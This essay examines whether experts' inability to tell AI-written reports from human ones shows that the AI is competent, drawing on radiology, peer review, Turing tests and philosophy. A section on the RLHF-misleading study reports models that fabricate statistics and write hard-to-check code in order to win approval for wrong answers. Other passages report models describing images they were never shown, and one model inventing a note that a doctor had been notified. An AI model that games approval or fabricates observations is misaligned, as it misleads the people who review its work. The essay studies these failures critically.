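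There is less evidence about the effect of time. The radiologists in the ultrasound study spent 1.8 minutes on each pair with an edited report and 1.2 minutes on each pair with an unedited one, but they were less accurate on the edited reports. The extra time probably did not cause the mistakes, since people tend to take longer over difficult decisions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did no better with 15 minutes than with five, though the 15-minute test used a different model. To measure the effect on reports, researchers would need to assign time limits at random. A radiologist with ten seconds to judge a report might recognise a familiar phrase but would have no time to notice that two findings contradict each other.

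Telling readers the base rate can greatly change the deception rate. If a reader with a d-prime of 1 is told that 20% of the texts come from a machine and makes the best possible use of this information, the deception rate will be about 81%. If the same reader is told that 80% do, the deception rate will be about 3%, and the human baseline will fall from 97% to 19%.

Researchers can tell all readers the true proportion of machine-written texts, which makes response bias easier to interpret, or ask them afterwards how many they had expected. Choosing the source of each text at random also helps, because readers then can't use their earlier answers to guess the source of the next text.

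### What a study needs to report

Many of these choices are reasonable, and no single set-up suits every purpose. A hospital that plans to have radiologists edit AI drafts should test edited drafts, for example. But readers can interpret a deception rate only if the researchers report:

- The model and its version, the full prompt, the information that people supplied, the number of drafts they discarded, and any editing.
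- Who wrote the human texts, when, under what conditions, and with what help from translators, templates or grammar software.
- How the researchers matched the human and machine texts for subject, length and layout. Publishing the texts lets others look for clues that the researchers missed.
- The readers' specialties, their experience with machine writing, any practice or feedback they received, and any involvement in preparing the texts.
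- What the readers knew about the purpose of the study and the share of machine texts, and when they learned it.
- The exact question and possible answers, the time allowed, and whether readers could see evidence such as a scan or ask the author questions.
- The number of human and machine texts, and how often each reader gave each answer to each kind.
- A margin of error that allows for repeated judgements by the same reader and about the same text. If the study claims that readers could not tell the texts apart, it should also state the largest difference that it would treat as negligible, chosen before the researchers saw the results.

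*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* meets several of these requirements, including matched texts and separate results for each reader on AI and human articles.

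## Does fooling experts show competence? The argument premise by premise

Suppose that a study meets all of these requirements and its specialists still cannot tell a model's reports from their colleagues'. Many people would see that as a sign of competence: the model must be able to do the task that the reports describe, correctly and reliably. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it needs four premises:

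1. Experts could not tell the machine's reports from human ones.
2. Experts would have noticed incompetent work.
3. Only competence can explain why they noticed nothing.
4. Competence at writing the report carries over to the task it describes.

Premise (2) is false if the reports contain mistakes that experts overlook. Premise (3) is false if the reports are free of mistakes for some reason other than the model's competence, even if the experts read them carefully.

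### What counts in the argument's favour

A practical version of the argument makes no claim about intelligence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper on the three-party test, Jones and Bergen (2025) call the test a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Such a system could take over the parts of jobs that consist of short conversations, regardless of what it understands. By the same reasoning, if a surgeon acts on a machine's report exactly as on a radiologist's and never notices the switch, the machine has replaced the radiologist as far as the surgeon is concerned.

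In small talk, passing as human is enough, because both sides want only the conversation. A medical report also has to be accurate about the patient, for example about whether a particular wrist is fractured. Jones and Bergen borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" for machines that pass as human. A counterfeit banknote works as money until a bank checks it, and a surgeon can similarly act on a false report for weeks before anything reveals the mistake.

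Jones and Bergen themselves describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness. They say that, to the extent that it measures intelligence, it should count as one kind of evidence among others. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* where they argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, who wrote about the comment for UC San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had already met the first two tiers.

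*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes writers who point out that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write.

How strongly a pass suggests competence depends on how often an incompetent model would also pass. Suppose a competent model would pass 80% of studies in which experts judge authorship, and a fluent but incompetent one would pass 60%. Someone who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being competent should raise that estimate to 57% after a pass. If an incompetent model would pass only 10% of the studies, the estimate should rise to 89%.

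A second study of the same design would usually add less than the first, because whatever allowed an incompetent model to pass once would probably allow it to pass again. Olympiad problems have right answers, and a model that can't do the mathematics will rarely find them. Most of the support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion therefore comes from the expert tier, and the conclusion would hardly change without the Turing test.

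How well experts can tell machine-written reports from human ones varies from study to study. The physicists recognised most of the AI research plans, and many studies that found accuracy near 50% were too small to rule out moderate skill. But some results, such as the physicians' labels for GatorTronGPT's clinical notes, are close enough to chance that it is worth granting the premise and asking what follows from it.

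### Would experts notice bad work?

Medical journals have tested how well experts notice bad work by people by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the journal was about to publish, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that the 221 who replied spotted a median of two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed how many errors they found.

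A larger experiment at the same journal had a similar result. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed at least two-thirds. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a small effect. More than 60% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection missed even the most frequently caught error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

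These reviewers had advantages over most judges in authorship studies. Their job was to find faults, and a careful reader could see the faults in the paper's methods. The five clinicians in the spine study were asked who wrote each report and had no scans to check the reports against. The German physicians and humanities scholars who judged medical essays rarely mentioned errors in content.

The counts may understate what reviewers noticed, though. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care, was one of the reviewers in the eight-error experiment. After Smith cited the experiment in a later article, she wrote to *Times Higher Education*, recalling that she had listed three "fatal flaws" and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted more. The journal never asked, and she suspects that many other reviewers also stopped once they had written enough to get the paper rejected.

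Her objection matters here because a reader needs to find only one serious flaw to conclude that work is bad, and 84% of the reviewers in Godlee's experiment found at least one. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of catching each major error, roughly the rate in Schroter's experiment, independently of the others. The reader will catch at least one error in 96% of papers that contain nine, but in only 30% of papers that contain one.

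We can therefore expect experts to notice work that is bad throughout but often miss a single serious mistake in otherwise sound work. A model that writes 19 good reports and overlooks a tumour in the twentieth may be too unreliable to use, but a specialist who reads all 20 without the scans probably won't notice the omission.

A specialist who notices a mistake may not suspect that a machine wrote the report, because human colleagues make mistakes too. Resident 1 in the spine study gave the AI reports low marks but still took most of them for human work. If specialists caught 30% of serious mistakes and took half of those as signs of a machine, a serious mistake would lead them to identify a machine-written report only 15% of the time.

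### Could something other than competence explain it?

Now suppose that the text contains no mistakes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

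The philosopher Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. McDermott (2013) quotes him in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* and adds that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with it.

McDermott, a computer scientist, disputes Block's claim that a machine answering from a stored table of replies lacks intelligence. If scientists had a complete computer model of a human mind, a program could work out all the model's replies in advance and store them in a table, much as programmers speed up software by storing answers for later use. McDermott argues that if we would credit the original model with thought, we can't simply assume that the table has none. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its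 linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal workings.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro objects that the lookup table would be larger than the observable universe, so any system that engineers can build must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. Gilestro extends the point to language models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text probably took up 30 to 100 times as much. The model can't have stored all that text, so it must have extracted general patterns from it.

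The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised Block's objection against Chen and colleagues in the comments at Daily Nous, considers the system's size irrelevant. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right answers, how large it has to be is an open question.

For short, formulaic reports, the table can be small. A radiologist could write ten stock sentences for each of the five discs in the lower back, and those 50 sentences would combine into 100,000 reports. A program that looked up the right sentence for each finding could write accurate reports in the radiologist's words without any knowledge of spines, as long as somebody else examined the scan and typed in the findings.

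ChatGPT-4o is not a lookup table, but in the spine study it also relied on people, who supplied the findings. In the ultrasound study, a radiologist corrected the model's reports before the second group of readers saw them. When experts find nothing wrong with such reports, this is partly because the people who supplied the findings or made the corrections were competent. Experiments on style suggest that a convincing style may also contribute.

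An even simpler program could do without the findings. It could store 50 reports that radiologists wrote about healthy patients and issue one at random for each new scan, without opening the image. Specialists who read only the text would label these reports as human just as often as any other report of a normal scan. If 90 of every 100 patients had normal scans, 90% of the reports would be true, but the program would miss every patient who was ill.

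Letting readers see the scans would help, but they would need to check enough of them. With 20 reports, there is a 12% chance that all the patients are healthy and the readers find no mistakes. Language models that write reports from images do far more than this program does, but a high deception rate would not distinguish them from it.

### From the report to the work it describes

Someone can write a convincing report without being able to do the work it describes, just as a sports journalist can write a good account of a tennis final without being able to return a serve. This limits what the reports in many of these studies can show. ChatGPT-4o described spines that it had not examined. The AI systems in the physics study planned research that nobody carried out, so a plan that impressed the reviewers might still have failed at the telescope.

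*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about Chen and colleagues' comment, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" that people are tempted to treat as a single thing. If these abilities are partly separate, success at one task is weaker evidence about the others, so researchers have to test the ability they care about.

A good report written by a person is often evidence that the person can read scans. Radiologists learn to write reports while learning to read scans, and few people can do the first well without the second. A language model can learn how reports sound from text alone. Maudlin compares the situation to recognising fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is normally enough to tell that something grew on a plant, but would not be if we knew that many people were making convincing imitations. A report that would be strong evidence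 of a radiologist's skill can therefore be weak evidence of a model's.

Researchers could measure how weak the link is between writing convincing reports and reading scans accurately. If they found that the models with the most convincing reports also read scans most accurately, a convincing report would be stronger evidence of a new model's accuracy than it is now.

For some texts, such as proofs, translations and summaries, writing the text correctly is the task. Someone who writes out a correct proof has done the mathematics. But the premise then applies only to correct texts, and judging who wrote a text does not establish that it is correct.

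### Do critics ask more of machines than of people?

Gilestro argues that many critics of AI define genuine intelligence so that a machine could never have it, whatever it did. This is the "mimicry trap" of the title. The main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. By Gilestro's account, printers there refused to believe that an African woman had written it, and eighteen prominent citizens questioned her before they vouched for her authorship. White poets did not have to undergo such questioning. Thomas Jefferson still called her poems "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the comparison is about faulty reasoning and does not equate the moral situations.

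A 2025 study by Loru and colleagues compared language models and ordinary people with professional raters of news sources. According to Gilestro, the models agreed with the professionals on 85% to 97% of unreliable sources, while the people did about as well as guessing. Yet the researchers warned of an "illusion of knowledge" in the models. Gilestro has a point, because agreement with expert ratings, unlike a deception rate, measures how well a system did the task. It should count in the models' favour whatever goes on inside them.

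The charge also applies to *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues. Feser, a philosopher, argues that computers only simulate intelligence, as stage magicians only simulate magic, and that we know this from the methods they use. By this argument, better performance would only make the simulation more convincing, so no performance could count against the view. The view also has little bearing on competence, because a program that found every fracture would be competent at finding fractures even if it understood nothing.

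The objections about planted errors and supplied findings are different because they also apply to people. It is not a double standard to ask a model for the same evidence as radiologists, who have to pass examinations and read scans under supervision. No one gets a license for writing reports that other doctors can't tell from a consultant's. A student who turned a consultant's dictated findings into 100 flawless reports would have shown that they could write well, but they would still have to learn to read a scan.

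Gilestro allows for this kind of objection, calling it "a reasonable epistemological position" to accept a passed test as evidence but not as proof, and criticizes those who treat it as no evidence at all. A high deception rate is some evidence of competence, since a model that wrote nonsense would rarely achieve one. But a model can achieve a high rate and still be far too unreliable to write reports for a hospital.

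### Was fooling people ever the point?

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility. His example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that made headlines in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Many of its replies were canned, and it changed the subject when it couldn't handle a question. It fooled some judges for a few minutes but, in Marcus's view, contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

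Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, makes the same complaint about Jones and Bergen's experiment, because GPT-4.5 needed a persona to do well. But Marcus's claim that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without the persona overstates the result. Interrogators took ELIZA and GPT-4o for human about equally often, and they took GPT-4.5 without the persona for human more often than either.

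"Gullible" is also a poor description of specialists who misjudge reports. Goostman's judges could have pressed the chatbot when it dodged a question, but a radiologist who reads a plausible report without the scan has no such chance to test it. In both cases, the mistakes are weak evidence of what the system can do.

Gilestro accuses critics of discarding the Turing test once machines could pass it. That may be true of some, but others doubted the test before any machine had passed one as demanding as Jones and Bergen's. Block wrote in 1981 that human judges "may be too easily fooled by mindless machines", and Marcus made the same objection in 2014.

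Gonçalves offers a different defence of Turing, arguing that he never wanted machines to win through trickery. Turing began to write about "imitation" after breaking the Enigma codes, work that required studying a machine's behaviour from outside until he could predict it. He wondered whether a computer could learn to imitate a brain in that sense. In a 1951 lecture he warned that someone could choose a machine's lessons to build in the desired result, which he called "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass.

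This condition would disqualify Goostman, but it is less clear how it applies to GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not build the model to pass a Turing test, but Jones and Bergen wrote the persona for that purpose and chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass the test. On a strict reading of the condition, however, GPT-4.5's result without the persona may be the fairer one, and the model lost most of those games.

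Many report studies meet the condition better than Turing tests do. In the spine study, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for a report and did not tell it to seem human. If readers take such a report for a colleague's work, a deliberate attempt to trick them cannot be the reason. There are still explanations other than competence, because the readers may have overlooked mistakes or the model may have had help from people.

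### The AI Scientist

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from start to finish. It uses several language models to propose ideas, check them against earlier research, write and run the code for experiments, and write up the results. To find out how good its papers were, the team submitted three to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They called this "an AI scientist Turing test", and Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where several of them work, calls it "The 'Turing Test' of Science".

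The name is misleading in one way, because the experiment has no deception rate. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but their task was to judge how good each paper was. Their judgments are better evidence about competence than a deception rate would be, because the reviewers were at least considering the quality of the research.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers fell short.

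The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three average papers would have at least one accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Three weak papers, each with a 20% chance, would have at least one accepted about half the time. One acceptance in three is therefore compatible with papers that are somewhat better than the workshop's average or much worse. According to Sakana AI, the accepted paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers.

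Reviewers also often disagree. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in which two groups of reviewers judged the same submissions. Each group rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The workshop's decisions may have been more consistent, because NeurIPS is much more selective, but a single acceptance is still weak evidence of a paper's quality.

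People also helped choose the papers. At each stage, the team picked the most promising results, considering whether an idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers, and Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three without this selection, along with others and at greater cost. But recognising which experiments test the idea is a large part of being a competent researcher, and people did some of that here. To measure how reliable the system is, the team would have needed to submit a random sample of its papers.

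The choice of workshop may also have mattered. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" invited papers about methods that had failed, and the successful paper reported a negative result. A method can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and the two can look alike in a finished paper. The team checked the code, which made a bug less likely, but that check was also a human contribution.

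Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system often had naive or underdeveloped ideas, implemented the main idea incorrectly, or lacked rigour in its methods. It also repeated figures and cited sources inaccurately. When the team reviewed the three papers themselves, they agreed that one was good enough for the workshop but none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

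These papers date from early 2025. An automated reviewer that the team built gave higher scores to papers from newer models, so the faults are weak evidence of what such a system could do in late 2026.

The AI Scientist gives much better reason than the spine reports or the physics plans to think that competence at the report carries over to the task, because the same system ran the experiments and described them. That is stronger evidence than the paper's acceptance. Someone who wants to know whether the system can do research would learn more by rerunning its code than by reading the reviews of its paper.

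### Competent but easy to recognise

If experts recognise a machine's reports, that does not show the machine is incompetent. Block noted that good judges might identify a genuinely intelligent machine by its "machinish style". Asking them to rate its intelligence instead would not solve the problem, he added, because they might mark it down for the same style. The four physicists avoided that bias on average, since they recognised most of the AI plans and still rated them as highly as the human ones.

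A report can even be so competent that experts recognize it as machine-written. Suppose a model measures every vertebra on a scan and mentions a hairline fracture that most radiologists would miss. A specialist might label its report "machine" because no colleague is that thorough at the end of a long shift. The developers could then raise the deception rate by telling the model to leave out the measurements and the fracture.

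Jones and Bergen similarly used a persona prompt to tell the models to keep most replies under five words and that they did "not have expansive world knowledge". GPT-4.5 passed as human about twice as often with those instructions as without them.

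## The explanation from imitated style

One explanation for high deception rates, and for the persona prompt's effect on GPT-4.5, is that readers infer who wrote a text and how good it is from its vocabulary, tone, layout and apparent thoroughness. If so, a system that reproduces these features of expert writing can pass even when the content is wrong.

Researchers can test this hypothesis by varying a report's style and its accuracy separately. If the hypothesis is right, changing only the style should alter readers' verdicts a good deal, while replacing correct facts with wrong ones should make little difference. The table gives invented deception rates for four kinds of machine-written report.

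| Machine-written report | If readers judge by form | If readers judge by content |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in an expert's style | 60% | 60% |
| Correct, in a generic style | 25% | 55% |
| Wrong, in an expert's style | 57% | 20% |
| Wrong, in a generic style | 22% | 15% |

A study that uses only correct and well-written reports will produce a deception rate of 60% whether readers rely on correctness or style. To learn which they rely on, researchers also need reports that are incorrect, badly written, or both.

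We have good evidence that form affects authorship judgements. Readers in the German essay study, for example, hardly ever mentioned errors in content. It is less clear how far form also affects judgements about truth and quality. Three older experiments bear on that question, though all used models that were small even for their time.

### Invented threat reports

Security staff share short reports, known as cyber threat intelligence, about hacking groups and software flaws. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on thousands of such texts. They then gave it the first sentence of each of 56 real reports and had it make up the rest.

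Ten cybersecurity professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each read 28 real texts and 28 generated ones. They labelled every text "true" or "fake" and were not allowed to look anything up.

| | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) |
| Generated texts | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) |

The professionals believed the generated texts about as often as the real ones, and the gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. They were right 266 times out of 560, or 47.5%. The paper also gives their accuracy as 36.8%, which does not match these counts. The professionals were asked whether a text was true, not who had written it, so the 79% is not a deception rate.

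Ranade and colleagues then compared the generated texts that the professionals caught with those they believed, and found more language errors in the ones they caught. Most of the generated texts mentioned products alongside unrelated methods of attack, but the professionals tended to accept them if the sentences were well formed. We would expect this if they were judging by form. However, texts with garbled sentences may also have more garbled content, and the researchers did not vary the two separately.

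The ban on looking things up also makes the result hard to interpret. One generated text described APT41, a Chinese hacking group, as Russian, which a specialist might well notice. Another described a flaw in version 1.2.1 of a WordPress quiz plugin, when the real flaw affected versions before 7.0.1. Hardly anyone would know that from memory. The 79% therefore includes errors that the professionals had no way of catching without looking them up, as well as errors they should have caught.

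In an article for The Conversation, the researchers wrote that AI can produce false information convincing enough to fool experts in fields like medicine. They had generated a false abstract about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, but they tested only the cybersecurity texts on experts.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

In early 2023, several groups trained small, freely available language models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to get a similar chatbot cheaply. To test this approach, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own copies for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 paid raters on Mechanical Turk compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That suggests rough parity, since the figure would be exactly 70% if raters called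 40% of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. Before the training, LLaMA, the Meta model behind the best copies, wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards it did so in 81%. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Its factual knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that training on conversations clashed with what the test required, so the model may not have lost any knowledge. When they asked about two methods of training AI by trial and error, both ChatGPT and the copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong.

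This is fairly strong evidence that a change of style can win over non-specialist raters. But the training also made the models stay on task, whereas the original models often ignored the instructions, and raters have good reason to prefer an answer to the question over a ramble. Ratings also rose when the researchers used a larger model to copy ChatGPT, so they depended partly on ability.

### Rewarding answers that people approve of

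Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards the chatbot for answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

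In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers rewarded the model when a program passed its two easiest tests, as a stand-in for the judgment of a hurried reviewer.

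| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

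Time pressure probably contributed a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The readers had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. After the training, the model's arguments were less often self-contradictory, and it supported wrong answers with more convincing fabrications, such as made-up statistics presented as quotations. Its programs became harder to read, but even wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote.

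Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in more than 85% of cases. The model that predicted the ratings did not see the passage. In their post for ICLR Blogposts, they report repeating one version of the question task with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. This time the training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain a model on the programming task.

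These problems greatly weaken the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but they matter less for the question of what sways readers. The model was trained on questions it could not answer, with rewards from another model that could not check its answers. It had little to learn except how to sound convincing, and people then approved more of its wrong answers.

But people were persuaded by more than style. A made-up statistic is false content, which they could have checked against the passage with more time. The experiment therefore supports a broader version of the hypothesis, in which readers rely on whatever they can assess without checking the facts.

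### Describing scans that nobody supplied

Later work with stronger models suggests that text can still look convincing when its content is wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds tended to judge dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about images without supplying any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times for each, again without supplying the image. It diagnosed disease far more often than it called the image normal, and its diagnoses included heart attacks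 and melanoma. Newer models may do this less often.

The same team built a real and more sophisticated version of the imaginary program that issued reports without opening the scan. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because the wording of the questions contained clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues describe some of its explanations as indistinguishable from those written by people.

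A model can also copy a phrase that describes an action nobody took. Radiologists who find an urgent problem often note in the report that they have told the patient's doctor. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), a model called MedVersa invented a statement of this kind. A reader could easily take such a sentence as a sign that a conscientious human wrote the report.

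This evidence shows that models can reproduce the form of a specialist's report without the observations that should support it. It does not directly test whether the style deceives specialists.

### Form that takes knowledge

The main argument against the hypothesis is that good imitation may require knowledge. PARRY needed little because its role made its mistakes look like illness, but specialist writing usually requires more. Readers recognise an expert's style partly by its correct, or at least sensible, content, such as measurements in the normal range and citations that fit the claim.

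The physicists recognised AI research plans partly by their unrealistic timelines in round numbers. To produce a realistic timeline, a model would need a fair idea of how long it takes to get time on a telescope, process the images and rule out false signals. A reader who relies on the timeline is judging both form and content, so it would be unfair to say that a plan with a realistic timeline had merely copied the style.

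One of Gudibande's results shows that imitation can also make a model more accurate. When the researchers trained the larger LLaMA model only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions, its score on Natural Questions rose from 20% to 27%, nearly two-thirds of the way to ChatGPT's score. The model may have learned new facts or become better at using what it already knew.

Style also matters less in some tasks than the hypothesis suggests. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested language models as graders of mathematics. The researchers took 72 solutions by real students that a model had misgraded by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The model still misgraded 64 of them as badly as before and marked only two correctly. Because the researchers had selected solutions with large grading errors, we would expect a few marks to improve by chance alone.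 The students' untidy presentation was not the main cause of this model's errors, though human graders might react differently.

Current models also get much more of the content right than GPT-2 did. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a large study of chest X-rays in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. The rates of missed findings were 18.5% for the AI and 17.8% for the radiologists. If a reader mistakes one of these AI reports for a colleague's work, the report may well resemble a radiologist's in content as well as style.

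A writer needs medical knowledge to produce a convincing report, but also needs information about the particular patient to produce a correct one. The models that described missing images had learned real medical knowledge, such as what a melanoma looks like, but they had no information about the patient's skin.

### A kidney stone on the wrong side

Suppose that a CT scan shows a small stone in the left ureter, the tube that drains the left kidney. Here are two reports on it:

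| Version A | Version B |
|---|---|
| There is a 5 mm stone in the left ureter, with mild swelling of the left kidney. The right kidney and ureter are normal. | There is a 5 mm stone in the right ureter, with mild swelling of the right kidney. The left kidney and ureter are normal. |

Version A is correct, and Version B could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. Both are equally fluent and plausible, because stones occur on both sides and a blocked ureter makes the kidney above it swell. A urologist with 30 years' experience who sees only the text is no more likely to spot the mistake than a medical student.

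A reader can catch some similar mistakes without the scan. If Version B mentioned a stone in the right ureter but swelling of the left kidney, a doctor would suspect that one of the sides was wrong but wouldn't know which. If a report placed an inflamed appendix on the left, most doctors would be suspicious, because the appendix is nearly always on the right. If the doctor who requested the scan had written "pain in the left side", Version B would seem inconsistent with the request.

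Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, looked for conflicts of this kind in 10,000 real X-ray reports from three hospitals. A radiologist compared each report with the original request and found clear wrong-side errors in 120, or 1.2%. The true number may be higher, because the radiologist counted doubtful cases as correct if only the image could have settled them. At that rate, a set of 21 reports, the number ChatGPT wrote for the spine study, would contain no such errors 78% of the time. A model that made five times as many errors would still produce a set with none 27% of the time.

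Specialists can find many planted errors in reports when that is their task. According to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), researchers put 150 errors into 100 reports, including some that confused left and right. Senior radiologists found 89% of the errors. They did much better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did with planted errors in research papers, perhaps because the reports were shorter and the radiologists knew to look for mistakes.

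Software that only reads the report has the same limits as a person. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) changed the location of findings in real reports, for example by moving a 12 mm brain lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, flagged 82% of the CT reports with errors of this type and 49% of the MRI reports. But every report in the test contained an error, so there is no false alarm rate, and without one we can't tell how much GPT-4.1 really noticed. It could have identified a swapped side only if something else in the report revealed the swap.

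The kidney stone example also shows a problem with testing the style hypothesis. Readers without the scan will label Version A and Version B as human equally often. The hypothesis predicts that changing only the facts will make little difference, but the result would be the same if readers ignored style and thought hard about the content. To test whether readers neglect content, researchers have to use errors that a careful specialist could notice, such as a stone and a swollen kidney on opposite sides, or let readers see the scan.

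Even readers who have the scan may not check it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestion was only a category, so fluent prose cannot explain the effect. The review raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes people even more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

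## Checks that measure competence directly

Researchers can measure a model's competence without asking anyone to guess who wrote a text. They can ask experts to compare the quality of the model's work and people's work. Researchers can also test the work itself, for example by running an experiment the model proposed or checking a proof it wrote.

### AI reviews against paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, with human reviews of the same 124 papers. The 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high, so Claude was being compared with good human reviews.

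Claude reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had only the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In the "tuned" condition, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice depended on the order, so neither review won.

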